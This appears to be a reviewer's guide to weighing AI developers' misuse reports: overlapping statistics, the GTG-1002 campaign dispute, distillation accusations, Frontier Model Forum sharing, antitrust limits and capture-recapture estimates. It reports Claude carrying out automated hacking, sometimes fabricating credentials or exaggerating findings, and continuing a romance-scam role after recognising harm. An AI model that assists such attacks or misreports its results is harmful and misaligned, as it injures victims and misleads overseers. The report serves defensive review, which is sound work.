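Verizon's 2026 breach report is easier to mistake for independent confirmation. Its AI section reuses 793 of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, so adding the two figures would give 1,625 actors instead of 832. The median number of techniques per actor is also similar, at 15 in Verizon's version and 16 in Anthropic's, as one would expect from nearly identical samples. National Law Review notes that Verizon also cites Anthropic's reporting from November 2025.

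Anthropic discloses the overlap in its summary of the study, which mentions the publication in Verizon's report. Readers who see the numbers in the press may not learn of the overlap, and press coverage can distort the numbers. TechTarget wrote that attackers used AI "across 15 ATT&CK techniques", which sounds like a total, but 15 is the median per actor. The accounts in Anthropic's study used 482 techniques in all.

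Another figure changed meaning when it was repeated. Verizon (2026) announced that, "in an AI world", 31% of breaches start with the exploitation of a software flaw. That figure includes every such breach, whether or not the attacker used AI. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber response team, then published *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), whose full headline applies the 31% to AI-assisted attacks.

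The rest of Verizon's report provides outside evidence because it draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches instead of on AI accounts. It can show that attackers are exploiting software flaws more often, but not that AI is the reason, and its 2025 data predate the latest models. A register can record where each finding originated, such as Anthropic's account records or ESET's malware samples, so that two publications based on the same records are counted only once.

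### Outside sources for each blind spot

| Blind spot | What the developer may miss | Outside source that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the actor's own machines | Everything the local model does | Security firms that obtain the software, as ESET did with PromptLock; human rights groups that document what happens to the people targeted |
| Several vendors' models | The parts of the operation that ran on other models | Other developers' reports and warnings, such as OpenAI's tip before the Kenya case |
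| Reseller relays | How many people share an account, and who they are | Investigators who study the relay networks, such as Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Stolen customer keys | That someone other than the customer is making the requests | The customer, who may notice unexplained use; firms that investigate the original theft |
| Zero data retention | What a user asked in the past | Victims and security firms, for cyberattacks; grant records, publications and government assessments, for research |
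| Work split into harmless-looking pieces | The purpose that connects the requests | Investigators who find the finished product in use, as Microsoft did with the malware on hotel networks |

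## Judging what was held back, and why

Developers also leave out things they did see. An investigator may know the victim's name, the attacker's servers and the mistake that gave the attacker away, and publish none of them. Developers often have good reasons to withhold such details and other reasons to publish as much as they can, and both affect which cases a reviewer gets to read.

### Reasons to publish less or more

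| Motive | Effect | How it probably tilts the published cases |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting victims | Less | Towards cases whose victims can stay anonymous, so that nobody can ask them to confirm the account |
| Live investigations | Less | Towards older cases that the police have finished with |
| Not teaching attackers how the developer caught them | Less | Towards careless actors, and detection methods that the developer can afford to reveal |
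| Legal exposure | Less | Towards actors who are unlikely to sue, and away from failures that customers could sue over |
| Dangerous content | Less | Towards hacking and propaganda, and away from biology |
| Public duty | More | Towards the most harmful cases, including those that embarrass the developer |
| Credit for vigilance | More | Towards cases that the developer caught early and by itself |
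| Policy influence | More | Towards foreign rivals and subjects that lawmakers are debating |
| Sales of security products | More | Towards new and alarming threats |

Several of these motives appear in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic describes break-ins at an airline, an energy company and a technology provider without naming them. It withheld the institutions and countries in its biology cases, and shared some details of the dating-app network only with Apple and Google. It names the Chinese developers it accuses of copying Claude, but refers to the American company that Zhipu also targeted only as "another leading US frontier lab". Anthropic may have been protecting that company as a victim, but readers who want a second account don't know whom to ask.

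Anthropic also stresses that attackers who used stolen API keys took them from customers and never broke into Anthropic's systems. Outsiders can hardly check this claim, and customers and regulators would question Anthropic closely if it were wrong.

Anthropic says it publishes because it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse". That statement alone is weak evidence of its motives, but Anthropic also published details that a company seeking only credit for vigilance would probably have left out. In the dating-app case, Claude stayed in its invented role in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness, but continued.

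Google's interests are more mixed, because it sells both security services and Gemini. Its February 2026 tracker has a "Get a Demo" link above the findings, but in it Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not seen state-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI. An alarming finding would have helped Google sell security services, which is a reason to trust this reassuring one. But an alarming finding could also have made Gemini look dangerous, so Google may have had a reason to avoid one.

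### The dispute over GTG-1002

The best-known argument about missing evidence concerns the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described that November. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to the security news site BleepingComputer, Anthropic said AI had automated 80–90% of the work.

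Many security researchers were unimpressed. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that existing tools could already do everything it described. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer. Another critic pointed out in a commentary for SC Media that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group and that no government had publicly confirmed the attribution.

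Indicators would have let outsiders confirm that the attacks had taken place. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to step in, and where the model had made things up.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. He also said he could not reveal all the evidence pointing to China, but he described overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

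The office hours are weak evidence because a schedule is easy to fake. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Or they may just have thought Claude was the best tool available.

Klein described less automation than the headlines did. People had built the framework that directed Claude, and he called this framework the hardest part of the system. An operator entered a target and clicked a button, and Claude returned its findings. A person reviewed them before Claude tested the target's defences. The review was necessary because Claude sometimes fabricated credentials or exaggerated its findings. Klein still thought the same work would have taken about ten people without AI.

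These statements are compatible with the 80–90% figure if it refers to actions during the attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign consists of 1,000 actions, of which Claude performs 850, and that people spend 600 hours building the framework and 50 hours supervising. Claude performs 85% of the actions, but the campaign still takes 650 hours of human work. If the group reuses the framework for a second campaign of the same size, the human work falls to 50 hours while Claude's share of the actions remains 85%.

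Who can get such a framework therefore matters a great deal for a safety case. The most relevant later evidence is Anthropic's September 2026 finding that every class of actor it investigated now works this way. That finding also comes from Anthropic, so it does not independently confirm the 2025 account, but anyone can download and examine PentAGI, one of the public frameworks Anthropic mentions. New York University researchers had also automated large parts of a ransomware attack in 2025, so the basic claim was plausible from the start. None of this shows how often people stepped in during the original campaign, which Easterly had asked about.

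The case does not refute premise B, that a campaign which breaks into ten or more organisations needs at least two professional hackers. The attackers compromised only a "handful" of the roughly thirty targets, which SC Media's commentator takes to mean three to five, or 10–17%. CyberScoop wrote that the group breached at least thirty, so a reviewer who relied on its article would have thought the campaign met the ten-organisation threshold. Beaumont's main objection is also consistent with premise A, that attackers use AI to speed up known methods. If he is right that the techniques were all familiar, the report describes a new way of organising an attack but no new ability to break in.

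### What the 2026 indicators add

In September 2026 Anthropic published indicators for several of its cyber cases. The ones for the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates cover the attackers' internet addresses, their Telegram groups and where they sent stolen data. For GTG-20006, the Russian-speaking espionage group, Anthropic also names the malware. For the dating-app case, it lists domains, a server address and the identifiers of two apps. Anthropic gives no such list for the group in Hunan and doesn't explain the difference. State involvement alone is not the reason, because Anthropic published indicators for a group it links to Russian espionage.

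A company that finds one of these addresses in its logs learns that the attacker's equipment contacted its network, but not whether Claude directed the attack or a person typed the commands. The new indicators would therefore have satisfied Beaumont more than Easterly. The indicators also go out of date quickly, because operators can change servers in a day. Anthropic observed the dating-app network's server address in April, five months before it published the report.

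### OpenAI and the campaign against data centres

OpenAI depends on data centres, and in June 2026 it reported that operators in China were covertly stirring up opposition to them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) notes that the claim echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry. OpenAI filed the report under "Global Affairs" on its website.

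The evidence that the campaign existed is fairly good. OpenAI printed posts from X alongside its description of what the operators had asked ChatGPT to make, including comic strips about rising prices at a power grid operator's auctions. The comics drew on reporting by a real regional newspaper, and the posts linked to legitimate news stories. OpenAI acknowledges that the operators were exploiting existing concerns. It doesn't name the Chinese company where they probably worked, so no company could reply.

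OpenAI had a more direct stake in the second campaign, which criticised US tariffs and technology policy. It linked this campaign to X accounts that said their ChatGPT data had been compromised. OpenAI calls those allegations "entirely false" but offers no evidence, and a company is a poor judge of claims about its own security.

None of the accounts that made the allegations appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the link to the tariff campaign is based on public behaviour. Some of them reposted a ChatGPT-written post from the campaign, and accounts from both groups quoted the same tweet within a few hours. X had apparently suspended the accounts that quoted the tweet, independently of OpenAI, which supports the view that they were fake but not that they were Chinese.

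OpenAI goes further when it discusses motives. It finds the allegations' timing notable because they coincided with a new US tariff threat and followed a Communist Party meeting that made AI a priority. It also compares them with earlier Chinese campaigns against foreign rare-earth companies, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Mandiant had identified. Those campaigns show that the tactic has been used before. The timing adds little evidence, since trade tensions between the US and China are often in the news.

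OpenAI found no sign that foreign propaganda was influencing opponents of data centres. This conclusion runs against its interest, since evidence of such influence would have helped to discredit those opponents. Axios also reported in *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) that the campaigns do not seem to have been effective.

Others were less careful. Bloomberg's headline says that the accounts "fuel" the pushback. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from the think tank FDD, refers to "operators working on behalf of Beijing", whereas OpenAI had said that the people behind the data-centre posts likely worked for a private company with provincial government clients. A register entry should follow OpenAI's wording and can record that operators probably based in China used ChatGPT to write posts against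 American data centres, but not that opposition to data centres depends on those posts.

### The accusations of illicit distillation

Illicit distillation belongs in a misuse safety case because a model's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled copy. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the outputs used to train it contain little about those subjects. If so, a developer cannot assume that attackers seeking abilities like its model's will face its safeguards. However, the developers alleging distillation compete with the companies they accuse and hold most of the evidence.

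Google made the most reserved accusation. In February 2026 it described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It named no company and said such attempts came from researchers and private firms around the world. OpenAI and Anthropic had both blamed Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven developers, all in China. Google and Anthropic may attract different copiers, or they may have chosen to mention different ones.

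Anthropic gives the number of exchanges, meaning requests with their answers, for five of the seven. The daily averages below assume that "between May and July" means three full months.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
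| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Moonshot has the second-highest total, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic may have chosen the 14 days because they were unusually busy, so DeepSeek's average could also be misleading.

In a June letter, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts since April, as Tom's Hardware reported. The September report's total for an overlapping period is about five times as high. The report doesn't say whether Alibaba sped up after the letter or Anthropic traced more accounts to Alibaba.

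The letter went to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee shortly before a hearing on AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had argued in February that such copying undermines US export controls, and had called on policymakers to act. It also reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its own use of pirated books. Anthropic stood to gain from accusing Alibaba whether or not the accusation was true, so its interest is a reason to check the evidence but doesn't show whether the accusation is true.

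A count of exchanges only shows that someone sent requests. To support the full accusation, Anthropic must also show that the named company sent them, trained a model on the answers, and improved the model as a result. Anthropic attributes the campaigns with "high confidence" but has not published the account records behind this. Its evidence about training is stronger in some cases because the companies used Claude for the training work. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Anthropic has the least evidence about improvement. Its experiments show that distillation can produce large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but they don't show how much any Chinese model improved by training on Claude's answers.

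Moonshot is the only one of the accused whose staff gave a detailed answer. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's corporate business, denied that the new Kimi K3 was a distilled copy and credited its original architecture. 李 also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who was attacking the release, conceded that distillation could not explain K3's performance. A competitor's concession is stronger evidence than Moonshot's own denial. But Huang's denial that K3 copied an existing model leaves open whether Moonshot used some of Claude's answers in training.

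Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, then accused Moonshot of drawing on Claude Fable to build K3. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, who replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in fifteen days would be a world record. Those dates are evidence against Moonshot having built K3 from Fable's outputs, but weaker evidence against it having added some of them late in training. The argument also depends on when Moonshot first had access to Fable. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence.

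On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory naming Moonshot and five other Chinese AI companies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory lists Fable 5 among 18 US models that Moonshot distilled. Anthropic's own report, published two days later, does not mention Fable in its account of Moonshot. It says that the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus. The agencies may know something that Anthropic left out, but a reviewer should treat the claim about Fable as less certain than the claim that Moonshot used Claude.

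The advisory names five of the seven developers that Anthropic named, but the agencies probably relied to some extent on Anthropic's own records of requests to Claude, which would make the overlap weaker as outside confirmation. The agencies were cautious about the role of the Chinese state. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that they wrote "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that Beijing directed the campaigns.

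None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. The expert the article quotes against Anthropic, Tian Feng, used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months after the article.

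China's government has replied more fully. In July its Ministry of Commerce said that the American claims "lack any actual evidence", that distillation is common, and that US companies distil Chinese models too, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that after the advisory, the ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures. The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, but its replies do not address the fake accounts that make these campaigns covert.

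### Developers that publish little

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a regular series of misuse reports. SpaceXAI (which makes Grok), Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu do not seem to, though it is hard to prove that a developer publishes nothing, and any of them could start at any time. Meta has long reported on covert campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, but those reports mainly concern its social networks, not its AI models.

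Makers of open-weight models can't report misuse of downloaded copies, but many of them also run their models as a service. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek checked incoming requests to see which coding tools its customers were using, and Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations in full. Companies that can do this could also look for misuse.

Developers likely have other reasons for not publishing misuse reports. Investigators are expensive, and a threat report reminds customers that staff may read their conversations. Developers can also meet the EU code's duty to report serious incidents by writing to the AI Office privately. A Chinese developer that published reports might also have to expose its own government. For example, the customers whose requests DeepSeek passed to Claude included engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force.

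American developers may face a milder form of this pressure. OpenAI says its mission includes disrupting "authoritarian regimes" that misuse AI, so its reports are likely to include more cases from China, Russia and Iran than from the United States and its allies, whatever the real proportions.

A reviewer who ranked models by their number of published misuse cases would rate Claude as more dangerous than Grok, simply because Anthropic publishes such cases and SpaceXAI apparently does not. This gap in reporting matters most for open-weight models. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" favours Chinese open-weight models run locally.

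### Questions for grading a report

| Question | Raises the grade | Lowers the grade |
|---|---|---|
| What raw evidence can outsiders examine? | Indicators, published posts, malware samples | Only the developer's summary |
| Who else has confirmed it? | Someone with separate records | Someone repeating the developer's records |
| How confident is the developer? | A level of confidence for each claim, with reasons | One level for the whole case, or none |
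| What limits does it state? | Failures, gaps and other explanations | Only successes |
| What does it gain if readers believe it? | Little, or the finding hurts it | A sale, a law or a weakened competitor |

For example, Google's February account of the 100,000 prompts provides little raw evidence, only a count and part of one prompt, and cites no outside confirmation. Google says only that the range of questions "suggests" an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning, and that it lowered the risk from this particular attack. Google has an interest in protecting its model, but it named no competitor. The account is good enough to support a premise that someone has tried to copy a frontier model on a large scale, but not a premise about who did it or whether they succeeded.

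Each claim a premise relies on should get its own grade, because one report can contain both strong and weak claims. In OpenAI's June report, anyone can examine the data-centre posts it reproduced. The claim about who employed the operators depends on records that only OpenAI holds, and the denial of a data breach rests on OpenAI's word.

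## Using what developers share privately through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers share with competitors some of the evidence they keep out of their public reports. Anthropic, for example, gave the indicators from the GTG-1002 campaign to technology firms and research labs but not to the public. Six American companies also have a standing arrangement to share such evidence through the Frontier Model Forum. Reviewers outside those companies can't read what the members send each other, so they need to know what the arrangement covers and what they can reasonably ask a member about it.

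### What the members agreed to share

The Forum announced the agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work with its members' experts and lawyers. All the members signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary, and only members can take part so far. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the aim is to manage major risks to national security and public safety, including those from advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each item shared has to fit one of three categories.

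| Category | What it covers | Examples | A premise it could bear on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | Universal jailbreaks are publicly available on at most one day in five. |
| Threats | Attempts to manipulate a frontier model or gain unauthorised access to it | Possible threat actors, routes of attack, technical indicators | Attackers pay for their own access to the model. |
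| Capabilities of concern | Abilities of a model that could cause large-scale harm | Help with weapons or hacking, acting autonomously | A non-expert with AI cannot match a cybersecurity apprentice. |

The threats category is narrower than its name suggests. It clearly covers someone who uses stolen API keys, but it may not cover a scam network that opens ordinary accounts and asks for romantic messages, even though this breaks the developer's rules. The Forum also doesn't list fraud, surveillance or influence operations among the risks it wants to manage. A reviewer checking a premise about propaganda will therefore probably learn little from this channel, although much of OpenAI's public reporting is about propaganda.

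Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped notify researchers at other member firms about OpenAI's threat reports and about jailbreaks that Anthropic published. An item shared privately can therefore describe the same case as a public report, and a member that enters both in its register may count it twice.

The Forum has described only in general terms how it protects shared items. It says that its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Items go to the teams working on the risk in question. The Forum does not say whether those teams learn which company sent an item, or how soon after a discovery they usually receive it.

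The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, such as improving safeguards, testing models and profiling threat actors. One is informing internal policies and compliance procedures directly related to safety, which seems to let a member revise a premise in its own safety case. None of the nine clearly lets a member show what it has received to an outside reviewer. The closest is safety research that enables "independent capability and safety evaluations", but a company could support such evaluations without handing over anything it had received from a competitor.

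### What the Forum has disclosed about the results

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information under the agreement, ranging from security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks to better safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Shared datasets could be useful for safety cases, because two developers' test results are easier to compare if both used the same questions.

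The update omits the number of items, the number of threat actors and the names of the companies that contributed, so one member could have sent nearly everything. In May the Frontier Model Forum said the first year had brought "concrete safety and security improvements", but gave no example of a safeguard or premise that a member had changed. Its *Publications* page, whose latest entry dates from 31 July 2026, lists no second progress update.

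There are good reasons to keep a collection of working jailbreaks private, but they don't apply to a count of the items in each category. Attackers would learn very little from the count, and reviewers could use it to check whether the channel is in active use.

### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May brief, the Forum complains that people often confuse information sharing with incident reporting and incident response. If someone with a stolen API key used a developer's model to break into a power company and disrupt its supply, the developer might do all three.

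| Activity | Who is involved | When | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Developers, researchers and governments, which can both send and receive information | Continually, whether or not an incident has occurred | The developer tells other Forum members how the attacker obtained the key. |
| Incident reporting | The developer and a government body | After an event meets a set definition, usually with a deadline | The developer reports the disruption to the EU's AI Office. |
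| Incident response | The developer's own teams, those affected and sometimes outside specialists | As soon as someone identifies the incident | The developer disables the key and looks for other accounts the attacker used. |

In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Telling the Forum about an incident therefore does not fulfil any legal duty a developer has to report it.

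The Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits near misses and early warnings better than mandatory reporting does, and warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. The warning is plausible, though the Forum's members have an obvious interest in narrow reporting duties. If companies follow the Forum's advice, the first signs that a premise is going out of date will tend to be shared privately, where outside reviewers can't see them, and official incident reports will arrive later or not at all.

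### What members share about distillation

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect illicit distillation. The story relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Two months later the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, gave a more cautious account to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He testified that competition law had forced members to be careful even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Hendrix (2026) published the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

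The two accounts are compatible if the companies were sharing clues about who was copying their models without agreeing on what to do about it. A register can therefore cite the April story as evidence that developers share information about detection, but not as evidence that an actor banned by one company can no longer use the others' models.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August, cites a think tank's list of useful data that fuller sharing might include, such as where suspicious traffic comes from, how the accounts behave, and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a code, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text.

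### How competition law limits sharing

Competition (antitrust) law restricts agreements between rivals. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is very different from fixing prices with it. But Just Security explains that the legal risk depends on the facts of each exchange, so company lawyers have to review each one, and a busy researcher may decide that asking them isn't worth the time. In late 2024, US regulators also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can ask regulators for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, and by then a jailbreak may be out of date.

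The Just Security article argues for a bill that its authors helped to shape, and they concede that rivalry between the companies may also limit cooperation. Still, in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) also asked for clear guidance on which security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law. Since either rivalry or legal uncertainty could keep members from sharing, a member that has received nothing about a particular actor can't tell whether the other members never saw the actor or saw it and didn't report it.

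Two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would protect companies that exchange information about certain AI risks in good faith. These risks include distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea when it seriously threatens national security, and models that substantially help people develop biological or offensive cyber weapons. A company that relied on this protection would have to prove that it exchanged the information essentially only for security. The bill doesn't cover ordinary fraud, so it would do little to help check premises about scams.

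The bill would also protect agreements to delay a model's release, and most of the public argument in 2026 has been about slowing AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case that four consumers brought in September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The consumers allege that the companies agreed to slow development, and cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating the pace would require an antitrust waiver.

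*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning that the exemption would protect the leading companies from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. The Chamber asked them about slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities, so their answers don't show what they think of sharing lists of threat actors.

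In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) recommended sharing threat intelligence because it helps counter other threats besides distillation, and warned companies not to use intellectual property as an excuse for withholding information about risks.

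The narrower kind of protection has a precedent. In 2014 US regulators announced that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and in 2015 Congress wrote a similar protection into law. Just Security points out that guidance alone would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. The September lawsuit concerns a different kind of cooperation, but it may well make company lawyers more cautious about both kinds.

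### What a member can check and an outsider can ask

Members can use the channel to combine evidence that is inconclusive on its own. Premise C, for instance, is that no trained biologist in a weapons programme of concern is covertly using a frontier model for the programme's work. One developer may have a biologist's conversations without knowing who employs the biologist, while another has a payment record that names the employer. Together, the two records might refute the premise. Members could also compare their records of a hacking campaign that used several models, to see whether one person or a team was behind it, which premise B depends on.

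Shared jailbreaks are useful even sooner, because a member can test them on its own model the day they arrive. A jailbreak known only to the six companies wouldn't count against a premise about publicly available jailbreaks, but if it works on several models, other people may find it too.

An outside reviewer can't do any of this but can ask the developer for a dated statement that someone compared the shared items with each premise. It might read, with invented details:

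"On 1 December 2026 our head of threat intelligence compared all items received through the Forum since 1 June with premises A, B and C. Four items were relevant to A, one to B and none to C. We did not change any of the premises."

The statement makes a named person responsible for the check. If the reviewer later learns that the developer had received an item in August that contradicted premise A, the reviewer can ask that person why the premise stayed in the register.

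The statement proves very little about the premises. The absence of items about premise C could mean that no such biologist exists, that no member recognised one, or that a member recognised one but didn't share it. The developer also decides which items are relevant, and it has a reason not to reopen a safety case for a model it is already selling. A company that received five items in six months could sign the same statement as one that received two hundred.

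The reviewer can improve the statement somewhat by asking how many items arrived in each category, and whether the person checking them looked for the observation that would overturn each premise. Even then, the statement belongs in the register's date field, as a record of when someone last checked the premise. It shouldn't go in the evidence field, because the reviewer hasn't seen the evidence.

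### What two lists of actors could show

Pooled lists could also help estimate the total number of threat actors. Premises about frequency are hard to check because that total is unknown. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then estimate the total from the share of marked fish in a second catch. The same method would work for threat actors if two developers compared the names on their lists. The Forum has not published any such comparison.

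Suppose developer A finds 60 actors in a year, developer B finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. B has found 10 of A's 60 actors, or one in six. If B finds one in six of all actors, its 50 must be a sixth of the total:

60 × 50 / 10 = 300

The lists contain 100 different actors, so on this estimate the two developers have together found a third of all the actors there are. A reviewer could use that fraction as an estimate of the chance of detection, which is one part of the inclusion probability.

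The estimate assumes that B is as likely to find an actor A has found as one A has missed, which is no longer true once A warns B about actors it has found. If A's warnings lead B to 10 more actors from A's list, B has 60 names and shares 20 of them with A. The estimate falls to 180, even though the number of actors hasn't changed. The Forum exists to pass on such warnings, and the more effectively it does this, the more misleading a simple comparison of its members' lists becomes.

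Actors who use only one model have the opposite effect, making the estimate too high. Suppose that of 300 actors, 150 use only A's model, 100 use only B's and 50 use both. A catches 60 of the 200 actors on its model (30%), and B catches 50 of the 150 on its own (a third). Only the 50 actors who use both models can appear on both lists, and about 5 of them will (50 × 0.3 × 1/3). The estimate is then 600 (60 × 50 / 5), twice the real number.

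| Situation | On A's list | On B's list | On both | Estimate | Real number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actors use both models, and A and B find them independently | 60 | 50 | 10 | 300 | 300 |
| The same, but A's tips lead B to 10 more | 60 | 60 | 20 | 180 | 300 |
| Most actors use only one of the models | 60 | 50 | 5 | 600 | 300 |

The two errors can also offset each other. If A's tips led B to five more actors in the last row, the estimate would be 60 × 55 / 10 = 330, which is close to the truth only by luck.

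Careless actors are easy for both developers to find, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Matching the names can also go wrong, since one company may list a single group where the other lists three separate users. Even without these problems, chance could easily change the result. With lists of 60 and 50, eight matches instead of ten would give an estimate of 375, and thirteen would give about 231.

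Lists from six members could work better than lists from two, because with three or more, statisticians can partly check whether being on one list makes an actor more likely to be on another. Each company could also mark the actors it learned about from a tip and leave them out of the calculation. Someone at the Forum could do the matching and publish only the totals, so no company would have to show its list to a competitor.

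If the names match correctly, the two developers in the first example have found 100 different actors between them. That count doesn't depend on the assumptions about tips or loyalty, and it is enough to refute a premise that fewer than 100 are active.

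## Using MITRE ATLAS and ATT&CK without mistaking them for counts

MITRE's two catalogues, ATLAS and ATT&CK, are public, and every release comes with totals. In October 2026, ATT&CK contained 61 campaigns, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). These totals measure how much MITRE has documented and can rise in a year when attacks fall, so they can't serve as the outside count of attacks that developers' reports lack. The catalogues are more useful for checking whether anyone has documented a particular method, and whether attackers or only researchers have used it.

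### What each catalogue records

Both catalogues classify attackers' behaviour by tactic and technique, and many techniques have sub-techniques. For example, phishing is a technique for getting into a network, and phishing with a malicious attachment is a sub-technique. The catalogues also list mitigations, which are measures that prevent a technique or limit its damage. ATLAS illustrates its techniques with case studies, while ATT&CK links them to named groups, campaigns and software.

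ATLAS and ATT&CK have similar structures because MITRE (2021) took 14 of the 16 tactics in the first ATLAS website release from ATT&CK. The main difference is that ATLAS mostly covers attacks on AI systems, while cyberattacks that use AI as a tool belong in ATT&CK.

A developer whose model browses the web for customers might rely on the premise that no threat actor has taken over someone else's AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page (indirect prompt injection). The AI system is the target, so a reviewer would start with ATLAS.

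ATT&CK is the relevant framework for Premise B, that a campaign which breaks into ten or more organisations needs at least two professional hackers. Its October release added a relevant campaign against the Mexican government. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports that a previously unknown actor used Claude Code and a GPT model against nine government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The actor also tried to take over a local water utility. Even if the actor broke into all nine agencies, the campaign would fall one short of the premise's threshold, unless the utility counts as a tenth organisation. A reviewer would have to go back to Gambit Security and Dragos, the security firms that investigated, to find out how many organisations and people were involved.

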